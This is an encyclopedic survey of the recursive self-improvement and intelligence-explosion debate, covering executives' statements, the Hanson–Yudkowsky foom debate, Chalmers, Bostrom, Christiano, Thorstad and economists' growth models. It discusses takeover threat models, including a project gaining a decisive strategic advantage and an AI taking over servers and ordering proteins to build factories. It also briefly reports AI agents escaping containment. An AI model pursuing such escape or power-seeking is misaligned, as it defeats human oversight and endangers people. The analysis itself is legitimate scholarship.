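Pichai made that remark to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who published the transcript as *Sundar Pichai*. Kantrowitz had asked whether recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment, were a reason to worry about accelerating towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Pichai replied that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". He described loops in which AI agents help researchers with parts of model development, and expected these to keep advancing in 2027.

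The two statements are compatible, because Brin was talking about the start of a process and Pichai about its end. Both men described partial self-improvement with people still involved. The difference in emphasis suits the occasions, since Brin was presenting a new model and Pichai was answering a question about safety. Google also had a political reason for caution, since Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, had announced a bill to ban self-improving AI, according to the Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The article also reports that DeepMind's own safety assessment of the new model found no significant overall speed-up in AI research. Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, credited recursive self-improvement with the company's faster releases, according to The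 News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Investors are now betting directly on the idea. The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's trillion-dollar spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that current revenue could not justify it. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Another, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs, with backing and computing power from Google. The Singularity Institute had a similar plan in 2000, with a few volunteers and a donation.

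### Religion, ideology and promotion

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. He found that both groups of writers felt out of place in the present world, expected a perfect one to replace it soon and hoped to live there in better bodies. The modern writers imagined minds copied into machines instead of the dead being resurrected. Geraci also argued that these promises helped AI researchers win prestige and funding.

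Geraci's comparison with religious apocalypse fits Kurzweil much better than Hanson, whose copied workers earn a subsistence wage, or Yudkowsky, who now expects superintelligence to kill believers and unbelievers alike. Kurzweil answers that his forecasts come from data on computing. A prediction can also resemble a religious one and be correct. Anyone who warned in 1950 that a single war might soon destroy civilisation was describing an apocalypse, and within two decades there were enough nuclear weapons to cause one. The comparison is more useful as a warning about motives, because a person who hopes to escape death has a reason to expect rescue within their lifetime, and Kurzweil would turn 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity.

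Some of the people involved use religious language. In a recorded talk that Gizmodo quotes, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century was a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he had helped to fund.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticized the pursuit of AGI on political grounds. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued that these movements share members, donors and roots in twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, trying to build AGI continues that project and harms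 people with little power, such as badly paid workers who label data. They added that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, and should build systems for defined tasks instead.

The shared donors are real, as the history of DeepMind's funding shows. Some of the ancestry is real too, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. But the acronym is a poor guide to what people want, because it groups those racing to build superintelligence with those trying to ban it. Good's argument also doesn't rely on any view about human breeding. The paper's most persuasive point is the one about testing, which would be just as strong without the history.

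In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) sets the claims about self-improvement beside Anthropic's plan to list its shares that same week, at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. In a report commissioned by Anthropic, METR, which evaluates AI systems, attributed most of a recent acceleration at the company to help from AI. According to Salvaggio, METR said that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence because it might help competitors. Investors will pay more for a company if they think its progress is about to accelerate. Even a warning can serve as an advertisement, as when OpenAI tells investors that money may lose its role.

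Legg and Altman held these beliefs before they had anything to sell, so promotion cannot be the whole explanation. Talk of self-improvement can also harm a company by encouraging bills like Khanna's. But sincere belief in a claim is weak evidence that it is true, particularly in a field where people who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to apply for jobs.

Where a claim came from does not determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from dreaming of a snake biting its tail, and later experiments confirmed the ring. Profiting from a claim does not make it false either. Drug companies make money by saying their drugs work, and many of the drugs do. Regulators still require trials, because a company would probably say the same about a drug that did not work.

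The same reasoning applies to executives. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is about to accelerate its own development sharply. If an executive would announce this nine times in ten when it was true and eight times in ten when it was false, the announcement should raise the estimate only to about 33 per cent. If an independent auditor would announce it nine times in ten when it was true but only twice in ten when it was false, the auditor's announcement should raise the estimate to about 66 per cent.

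Researchers inside the companies fall between the two. According to Hindustan Times, a report by the firm Gladstone AI found in October 2026 that most of those it interviewed, including staff at Anthropic and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to emerge within three to twelve months. They know more than outsiders about what the systems can do, but their employers benefit if investors believe them. The forecast period ends by October 2027, but because partial loops are already running, nobody can check the forecast without first agreeing on what would count as emergence.

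## The debate over a sudden takeoff, 2008–2024

Who builds superhuman AI first matters more if a short lead would give a large advantage. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had first argued about self-improving machines in 1996, debated how large that advantage would be for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was the nickname for a sudden, or "hard", takeoff.

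### One project against the world economy

Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve itself until it was more capable than everyone else combined. Haggstrom (2013) summarises the scenario as a spiral of ever smarter AIs that might produce one able to take over the world within weeks, or even hours. Yudkowsky reasoned that farming, writing and science had made people far more productive without changing the design of the brain that did the inventing, but an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own program.

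Yudkowsky knew that a self-improving program could stall. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could change its own rules of thumb, including its rules for changing rules. It helped Lenat win a national tournament of a space-battle game two years running, but it soon ran out of improvements it could find by itself. Yudkowsky thought that EURISKO fell below some threshold of ability, and his main evidence for a threshold was human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the Moon.

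Hanson attributed the same history to culture. People can copy one another's ideas, so small discoveries pile up over generations. He expected machine intelligence to grow the same way, out of thousands of separate innovations, with no laboratory responsible for more than a small share. A project would have to buy or copy most of what it needed, and one that refused to trade would fall behind. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and on-screen editing in 1968. Engelbart hoped that better tools would help his team build still better tools. The tools helped, but they spread to everyone else, and his team never outgrew the rest of the industry.

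Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools sped up only a small part of the work, because human brains still did the hard part. He also doubted that AI projects could trade improvements, because two AIs with different designs might be no more able to exchange skills than two people are to exchange pieces of brain. Hanson expected common standards to solve this, as they had for other software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published their exchange as a free 730-page book. A post on Econlib supported Hanson's view that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places.

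Whether power concentrates depends on which side of this debate is right. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the world's productive capacity. If its discoveries leak out and other people's flow in, it grows about as fast as everyone else and still has about a millionth ten years later. If it keeps its discoveries to itself and doubles every month while the rest of the world doubles every year, it matches the rest of the world in about 22 months. A court could still enforce its orders against the project in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

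In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, and within three days it was beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this showed how quickly a simple method could overtake centuries of human skill. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task with exact rules, so success at it is poor evidence about how many separate tools a general intelligence needs.

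### Chalmers's argument and its critics

In 2010 Chalmers divided the argument into separate premises, which let philosophers dispute them one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. Unless some "defeater" prevents it, people will build AI within centuries.
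2. With the same proviso, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. With the same proviso, AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades.
4. So, if no defeater intervenes, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers's argument has a timescale of decades and centuries, so it makes a much weaker claim about speed than Yudkowsky's. For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in detail. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster.

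The second premise of David Chalmers's argument relies on an "extendible method", his term for one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Writing programs or training learning systems is probably extendible, but having children is not, since no improvement in the procedure would reliably produce geniuses.

The third premise depends on the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

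Chalmers offered little evidence for the thesis. He pointed out that Turing designed a computer, though he was not vastly more gifted than an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both objections are right, and they leave little support for the thesis holding across dozens of generations of machines.

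Chalmers could avoid the second objection, because his argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. But other abilities may not improve with it. A machine might write superb software and still be mediocre at winning an election or settling a land dispute, and it would need more than programming skill to take over from a government.

Defeaters are anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, including disasters, shortages, unwillingness and active prevention. Chalmers thought unwillingness and active prevention were the most likely, but when he raised the subject at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not stop the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. He also noted that if the first AI+ strongly wanted to build a better successor, others'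 reluctance might not matter. If a later AI+ had that desire, other AI+ systems might hold it back.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers answered that his definitions required every step to be at least a fixed size. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether anyone could keep taking steps of that size. Hanson called the conclusion too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would eventually produce the same intelligence. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or only 90 points in 300 years.

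A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody. If someone trained a teacher better than any before, that teacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because pupils' brains limit what even the best teaching can do. The parody shows that an activity can be applied to itself without producing runaway improvement. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator examined the proportionality thesis, which he thought might decide the question.

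Chalmers and Hanson disagreed about whether law could survive the singularity. Hanson compared people and intelligent machines to an older and a younger generation, who manage their conflicts through contracts. Chalmers doubted that people would have enough to offer machines much more powerful than themselves, or that such machines would have much reason to respect human law, and he cited the history of invaders' dealings with indigenous peoples. Hanson's comparison works best if machines never become much stronger than the institutions they deal with, which a sudden takeoff would make unlikely.

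### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated the missing evidence as an investment problem. He asked how much additional thinking an AI would gain by using its thinking to get better algorithms, faster chips or more chips, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. He sketched three possible outcomes: an "intelligence fizzle", an "intelligence combustion" and an "intelligence explosion".

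In the fizzle scenario, results grow only with the logarithm of effort. If an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself, it gains 6.908 units. When it adds those units to the original effort and tries again, it gains 6.915, and further rounds barely change the result. In the combustion scenario, AI adds gradually to an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up worldwide. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. In the explosion scenario, one system gains so much from improving itself that it outpaces the rest of the economy.

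The delay before the return arrives matters as much as its size. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few of the neutrons arrived late. If none had, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same ratio.

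An AI can improve quickly by rewriting its software or taking over existing servers, but it must wait years for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky's explosion therefore requires the quick gains to be large enough to sustain it, at least until the AI can bypass the slow ones. He imagined the AI ordering custom proteins from laboratories that deliver within three days and using them to build molecular factories. This step is the least convincing because it assumes that the AI could design working factories with few experiments, in a field where designs often fail for unforeseen reasons.

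Yudkowsky again drew his evidence for large returns from evolution. Modern humans did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder for natural selection to find. He admitted that this version of the argument was badly oversimplified. Even a careful version would concern blind selection, and engineers might meet difficulties in a different order. He did not claim to have measured the returns, and he urged researchers to write down exact curves that historical evidence could contradict.

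### Bostrom's equation and the decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reduced the problem to one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for an online reading group, Katja Grace lists Nick Bostrom's three speeds of takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

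Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence, I. Let I and recalcitrance both start at 1, so that the AI initially gains one unit of intelligence a year. If recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = I, which is exponential growth. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, then dI/dt = I/I = 1, and the AI gains one unit a year forever. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = I², which is hyperbolic growth.

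| Recalcitrance | First three doublings | Intelligence after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | About 8 months each | 148 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years | 6 |
| Falls in proportion to intelligence | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks | Infinite after one year |

Recursive self-improvement occurs in all three cases, but it slows down in the second. The result also depends on the assumption about effort. Bostrom expected investors and governments to commit large resources once a project looked promising. If total effort grew with the square of the AI's intelligence, that intelligence would grow exponentially even with the rising recalcitrance in the table.

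In Bostrom's own illustration, recalcitrance falls. People outside the system supply a constant effort, enough to double its intelligence every 18 months. The AI then adds its own effort, which starts equal to theirs and grows with its intelligence. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

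On those figures, one project could gain what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If rivals follow the same curve a little later, then when the leader reaches 1,000, a rival one week behind is at about 100, one a month behind is at 25, and one six months behind is still below 4. With constant recalcitrance, by contrast, the leader in the table is always about 1.6 times as intelligent as a rival six months behind. An ordinary lead becomes decisive only if growth is so fast that one project finishes its takeoff before the next has properly begun.

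To gain power, the leader would then have to keep its methods secret and turn its intelligence into money, weapons or control of other people's computers. It would also have to stop its rivals before they caught up, and could then form a singleton. Each step can fail. Spies might steal the system, a government might seize the data centre, or the designs might need factories that the project does not own. Thorstad adds that a slower takeoff would give rivals and governments more time to respond, a point Bostrom accepted.

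As evidence that recalcitrance was falling, Bostrom noted that computing power had kept doubling under what he supposed was roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the research effort behind Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This correction matters less than it seems, because the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold over the same period. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, and each additional transistor took far less effort even though each doubling took far more. Thorstad's other objection is more damaging. Computers did not become a million times as intelligent, so the fall in effort per transistor does not show that intelligence became easier to increase.

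A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* also found Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff weak because part of it relied on an AI suddenly exploiting unused hardware and unread text. Developers seemed to have used much of both already, and each could give a boost only once.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a definition of slow takeoff that could be checked against economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, more than five times the present rate.

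A takeoff would count as "slow" even if successive doublings took sixteen, eight, four, two and one years. If that pattern continued, growth would reach infinity two years after the start of the one-year doubling. Only seven years would separate the start of the four-year doubling from the end of the one-year doubling. A legislature might have one or two elections in that time, which is still far longer than the hours or weeks in Yudkowsky's scenario.

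Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable, which customers will buy and rivals will copy. He did not think human evolution was a counterexample, because natural selection was not directed at building civilisations, whereas companies set out to build useful machines. He therefore considered a sudden gain in usefulness less likely from companies than it was from evolution.

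In discussions he and Christiano published in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that laws and habits might keep AI out of housing, medicine and much else, so output might never double in four years before a takeoff. If he is right, slow economic growth would not mean that a takeoff was far off. The two found one disagreement they could test, which was whether AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, the result is modest evidence for his view of how abruptly AI improves at mathematics, and much weaker evidence on whether one project could outgrow the world.

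### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, doubted that any mind could take off by itself. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence depends on the body and surroundings in which it develops. A human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor might die within a few days, and children who grow up without human company do not acquire ordinary human abilities. Most of what people can do comes from language, books and tools that other people made. He thought that surroundings would limit an AI with a better brain in the same way, and that civilisation as a whole would have to improve along with it.

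In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain works in a vast range of settings. People walked on the Moon with brains that evolved on the savannah, while chimpanzees in a human household do not learn physics. An AI would also have far richer surroundings than a child growing up alone, because developers can give it most of what people have ever written.

Chollet was right that a mind needs something to learn from, and the pace of experiments would limit how fast an AI could discover new facts about cells or materials. This counts against a takeoff lasting hours, but it gives no reason to think that people are already as intelligent as their surroundings allow. Thorstad notes that in 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. On that definition, one system can be much more intelligent than another in the same surroundings.

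### Thorstad's growth objections

Thorstad accepts that machines might approach human intelligence. He disputes only the growth that supporters expect afterwards, and he thinks they need to provide unusually strong evidence for it.

He begins by observing that good ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems themselves.

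The usual reply is that AI would also enlarge the research workforce. Progress speeds up if ability grows faster than difficulty, as with Good's succession of machines. The difficulty Thorstad describes would slow growth, but it would not by itself rule out an intelligence explosion.

This reply assumes that copies of an AI count as additional researchers. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author that replied to critics such as Thorstad, the co-author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer. A laboratory that hires more people eventually has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy would be as good as Ava. A critic answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. The copies would be most useful for running many experiments at once. They would help less with finding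 a new direction, unless their makers trained them differently.

Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. An algorithm can run no faster than its slowest part allows, and AI research also needs minerals, factories and electricity, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is the best argument against a takeoff in hours or days. But bottlenecks may only limit how much research speeds up. If it went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would still fit into a year, and most regulators would struggle with that. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a weak version of the hypothesis, which its authors consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but a short burst of dangerous progress is credible.

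Physical limits are a weaker objection. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that denser chips overheat and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts rule out endless growth, but not growth far beyond human ability. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Software can also improve without smaller transistors.

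The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only steady gains in performance. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times in fifty years, and he doubts anyone would claim that computers' intelligence rose as much.

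As with chess ratings, whether intelligence appears to explode depends partly on the choice of scale. Chalmers had conceded that if intelligence explodes on one measure, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. The objection holds against anyone who expects ten times the chips to produce ten times the intelligence. But it is less reassuring than it appears, since steady gains took chess programs from losing to club players to beating every human.

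### What language models changed

Language models showed that steady gains could be both expensive and useful. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's error in predicting text fell smoothly with more computing power, by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase. This is close to the weak relationship that Thorstad describes, yet those small reductions turned programs that produced fluent nonsense into ones that could write software and pass professional examinations.

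The cost of training models rose with the computing power used. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that GPT-4, which the company released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million to train. By the end of 2024, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek had all released models that matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests, and Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download theirs. People designed all these systems over months or years, using methods that had spread from company to company, and none of the systems came from one program rewriting its own code.

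Hanson was right about the competition. Innovations leaked, several projects stayed close in ability, and models got most of their knowledge from text that millions of people had written. But he had also expected general ability to need many specialised tools, whereas models with one fairly simple design learned to translate, program and discuss law. On that point the evidence favours Yudkowsky, although he has conceded that deep learning advanced faster and earlier than his 2008 position implied.

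The rest of their disagreement is still open, because it concerns what happens once AI can do most of the research. The models of 2024 could help programmers but could not replace a research team. Rivals that are a year apart while people do the research might stay a year apart once AI does it, and if progress followed Bostrom's hyperbolic curve, that one-year lead would become decisive. The high cost of training also has mixed effects on who holds power. A government can find a large data centre far more easily than a programmer in a basement, but fewer companies can afford to compete, and a thief who copies a finished model avoids most of the expense.

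The large amount of computing needed for training could even make the change more sudden. Training on a token, a word or piece of a word, takes about three times as much computing as producing one. Chips that spend two months training a model on 15 trillion tokens could therefore produce about 45 trillion in the next two months. At ten tokens a second for each copy of the model, that is enough for more than 800,000 copies running continuously, though real systems would manage fewer because they produce text less efficiently than they train on it. If the model were as good as a human researcher, then on the day training ended its owner would gain a workforce larger than any company's research staff. Several competitors might do the same within a year, so research could accelerate abruptly without any one of them gaining control of the world.

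## Economists' models of self-improving AI, 2015–2026

A sudden workforce of artificial researchers would keep progress accelerating only if their abilities grew faster than the remaining problems got harder. Economists had studied this balance for human researchers since the early 1990s, and after 2015 several applied the same ideas to AI.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer explained why human population had grown faster as it got larger, a pattern von Foerster and his colleagues had earlier fitted with a curve. He assumed that everyone is equally likely to invent something and that anyone can use an invention once it exists. A population ten times as large then makes ten times as many discoveries. Some of these improve farming, which feeds more people, who make still more discoveries. In this model, a population's growth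 rate is roughly proportional to its size, which fits the very long record reasonably well.

Kremer also found support for his model in geography. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, technology was most advanced in the largest of these regions and least advanced in the smallest. His model predicts this order, though four or five regions are a small sample.

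Better technology once produced more inventors, who improved technology further. This loop weakened when richer people began to have smaller families. AI could restore it, because a company can turn money or better software into more artificial researchers within weeks.

Charles Jones had meanwhile noticed a problem with models in which more researchers always bring faster growth. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but the economy did not grow any faster. His 1995 equation allows for this:

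dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- L is the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, some of them duplicate one another's work, and four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research staff adds the same amount to A every year, so each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last.

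If β is above 0, growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed, so steady growth requires more and more researchers. If λ is 1 and β is 2, for example, the number of researchers has to grow by 4 per cent a year to raise technology by 2 per cent a year.

### The condition for a runaway

To apply the equation to AI, let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI can do the whole of a researcher's job. The artificial workforce is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by the amount of research that each unit of computing power can do, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

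dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, then δC^λ is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Solomonoff had put artificial researchers into a similar loop in 1985, with cheaper chips in place of better software.

If p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and if p is above 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. So p > 1 and r > 1 are the same condition, though p and r are usually different numbers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent p, which makes the two easy to confuse.

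Suppose that A starts at 1, k is 0.7 a year and λ is 1. Small differences in β then lead to very different results:

| | β = 1.2, p = 0.8, r = 0.83 | β = 1, p = 1, r = 1 | β = 0.8, p = 1.2, r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| After 3 years | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| After 5 years | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| After 7 years | 30 | 134 | 312,500,000 |
| After 7.14 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

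In the last column, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, and all the doublings together take about 7.14 years (1 ÷ 0.14). After one year, however, the three cases differ by only a few per cent. Measurements of AI progress are much less precise than that, so a company could not tell from its first-year results which column applied to it.

The equation describes a growing number of artificial researchers, none more intelligent than the first. Ord therefore calls it a model of a "labour explosion". He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent whenever that would be more effective.

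### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in national statistics. His 2015 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, presented a model with several tests. He revised the paper in 2017 and published the final version in a journal in 2021.

His model has no artificial researchers. Its outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between computing and everything else is above 1, firms buy so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of their spending rises. Eventually almost the whole economy consists of information capital (computers and software), which produces more information capital. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share falls, and further improvements in it have little effect because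 the other inputs are scarce.

In a simulation, Nordhaus kept the labour force constant, made capital 10 per cent more productive every year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Economic growth became extremely rapid after about 70 years. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that, oddly, growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because the economy shifts towards its fastest-improving part.

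Nordhaus then checked six consequences of the model against American data, counting growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace labour with capital (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity was close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
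| Capital takes a rising share of income | The share rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share rose, especially through intellectual property such as software | Positive, but more than a century away |
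| Gains that statisticians miss in computing show up as higher productivity elsewhere | No broad rise had appeared by 2014 | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Nordhaus also examined spending in 89 categories of consumer goods and services since 1929. People spent a slightly smaller share of their money on whatever was getting cheaper fastest, which slows overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

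These results are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2014. They are much weaker evidence about the future, because the trends speed up in Nordhaus's own model. The tests were also not designed to detect AI improving itself inside a few companies, which could go on for some time before it affected national productivity.

In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model an economy in which firms collect data as they operate and use it to automate tasks. Data brings diminishing returns but never wears out, and combined with growing capital it can push output to infinity in finite time. Unlike Nordhaus's model, theirs does not require that capital can easily replace labour from the start, because the data eventually makes machines productive enough to take over one task after another. A low elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today would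 therefore not rule out runaway growth later.

*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, turns the six tests into a running scoreboard, with rules for deciding how strongly each indicator points to a takeoff. It warns that the indicators could all be consistent with a takeoff without proving that one is coming. For instance, capital's share of income might rise because a few firms gained more market power.

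### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones explained in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) why even extensive automation might not change growth much. They built on the economist William Baumol's observation about activities whose productivity barely improves, such as live music. A string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Mozart's time, so as manufacturing gets cheaper, live music becomes relatively more expensive and takes up more of the budget of anyone who still wants it.

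Aghion and his co-authors modelled an economy as a large set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another. When machines take over some tasks, those become cheap and plentiful, and spending moves to the tasks people still do. Growth then depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate for a very long time, because each new round of automation makes up for the shrinking importance of earlier rounds.

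In the same model, if machines do all the work of producing goods, growth can speed up without limit, though output stays finite at every date. If they also do all the work of producing ideas, output can become infinite in finite time. A single essential task that nobody can automate or speed up is enough to prevent either result.

In AI research, the last task might be choosing which problem to work on, or waiting for an experiment to finish. The argument is strong if such tasks are essential, but people often find ways around a scarce input. Recording lets one quartet play to millions, although each performance still takes half an hour. A laboratory with unlimited artificial researchers would also try hard to rely less on human judgement and run fewer experiments, and the model does not predict how far it would succeed.

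### How fast ideas get harder to find

The size of β is an empirical question. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues counted researchers in several fields for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that American research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so each researcher now contributed about one forty-first as much to growth. Their figures imply an r of only about 0.3 for the economy as a whole.

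The estimate for computer chips is very different. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, which is just over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, which puts r at nearly 5. So β can be well below λ even when ideas are getting harder to find, as they were in chips. This estimate probably attributes too much of the progress to research, however, since the industry was also building far more expensive factories.

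A software-only runaway depends on the value of r for software. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of program by comparing how quickly the programs became more efficient with how quickly the research going into them grew. The central estimate was below 1 for chess programs and above 1 for most of the others, with wide margins of error.

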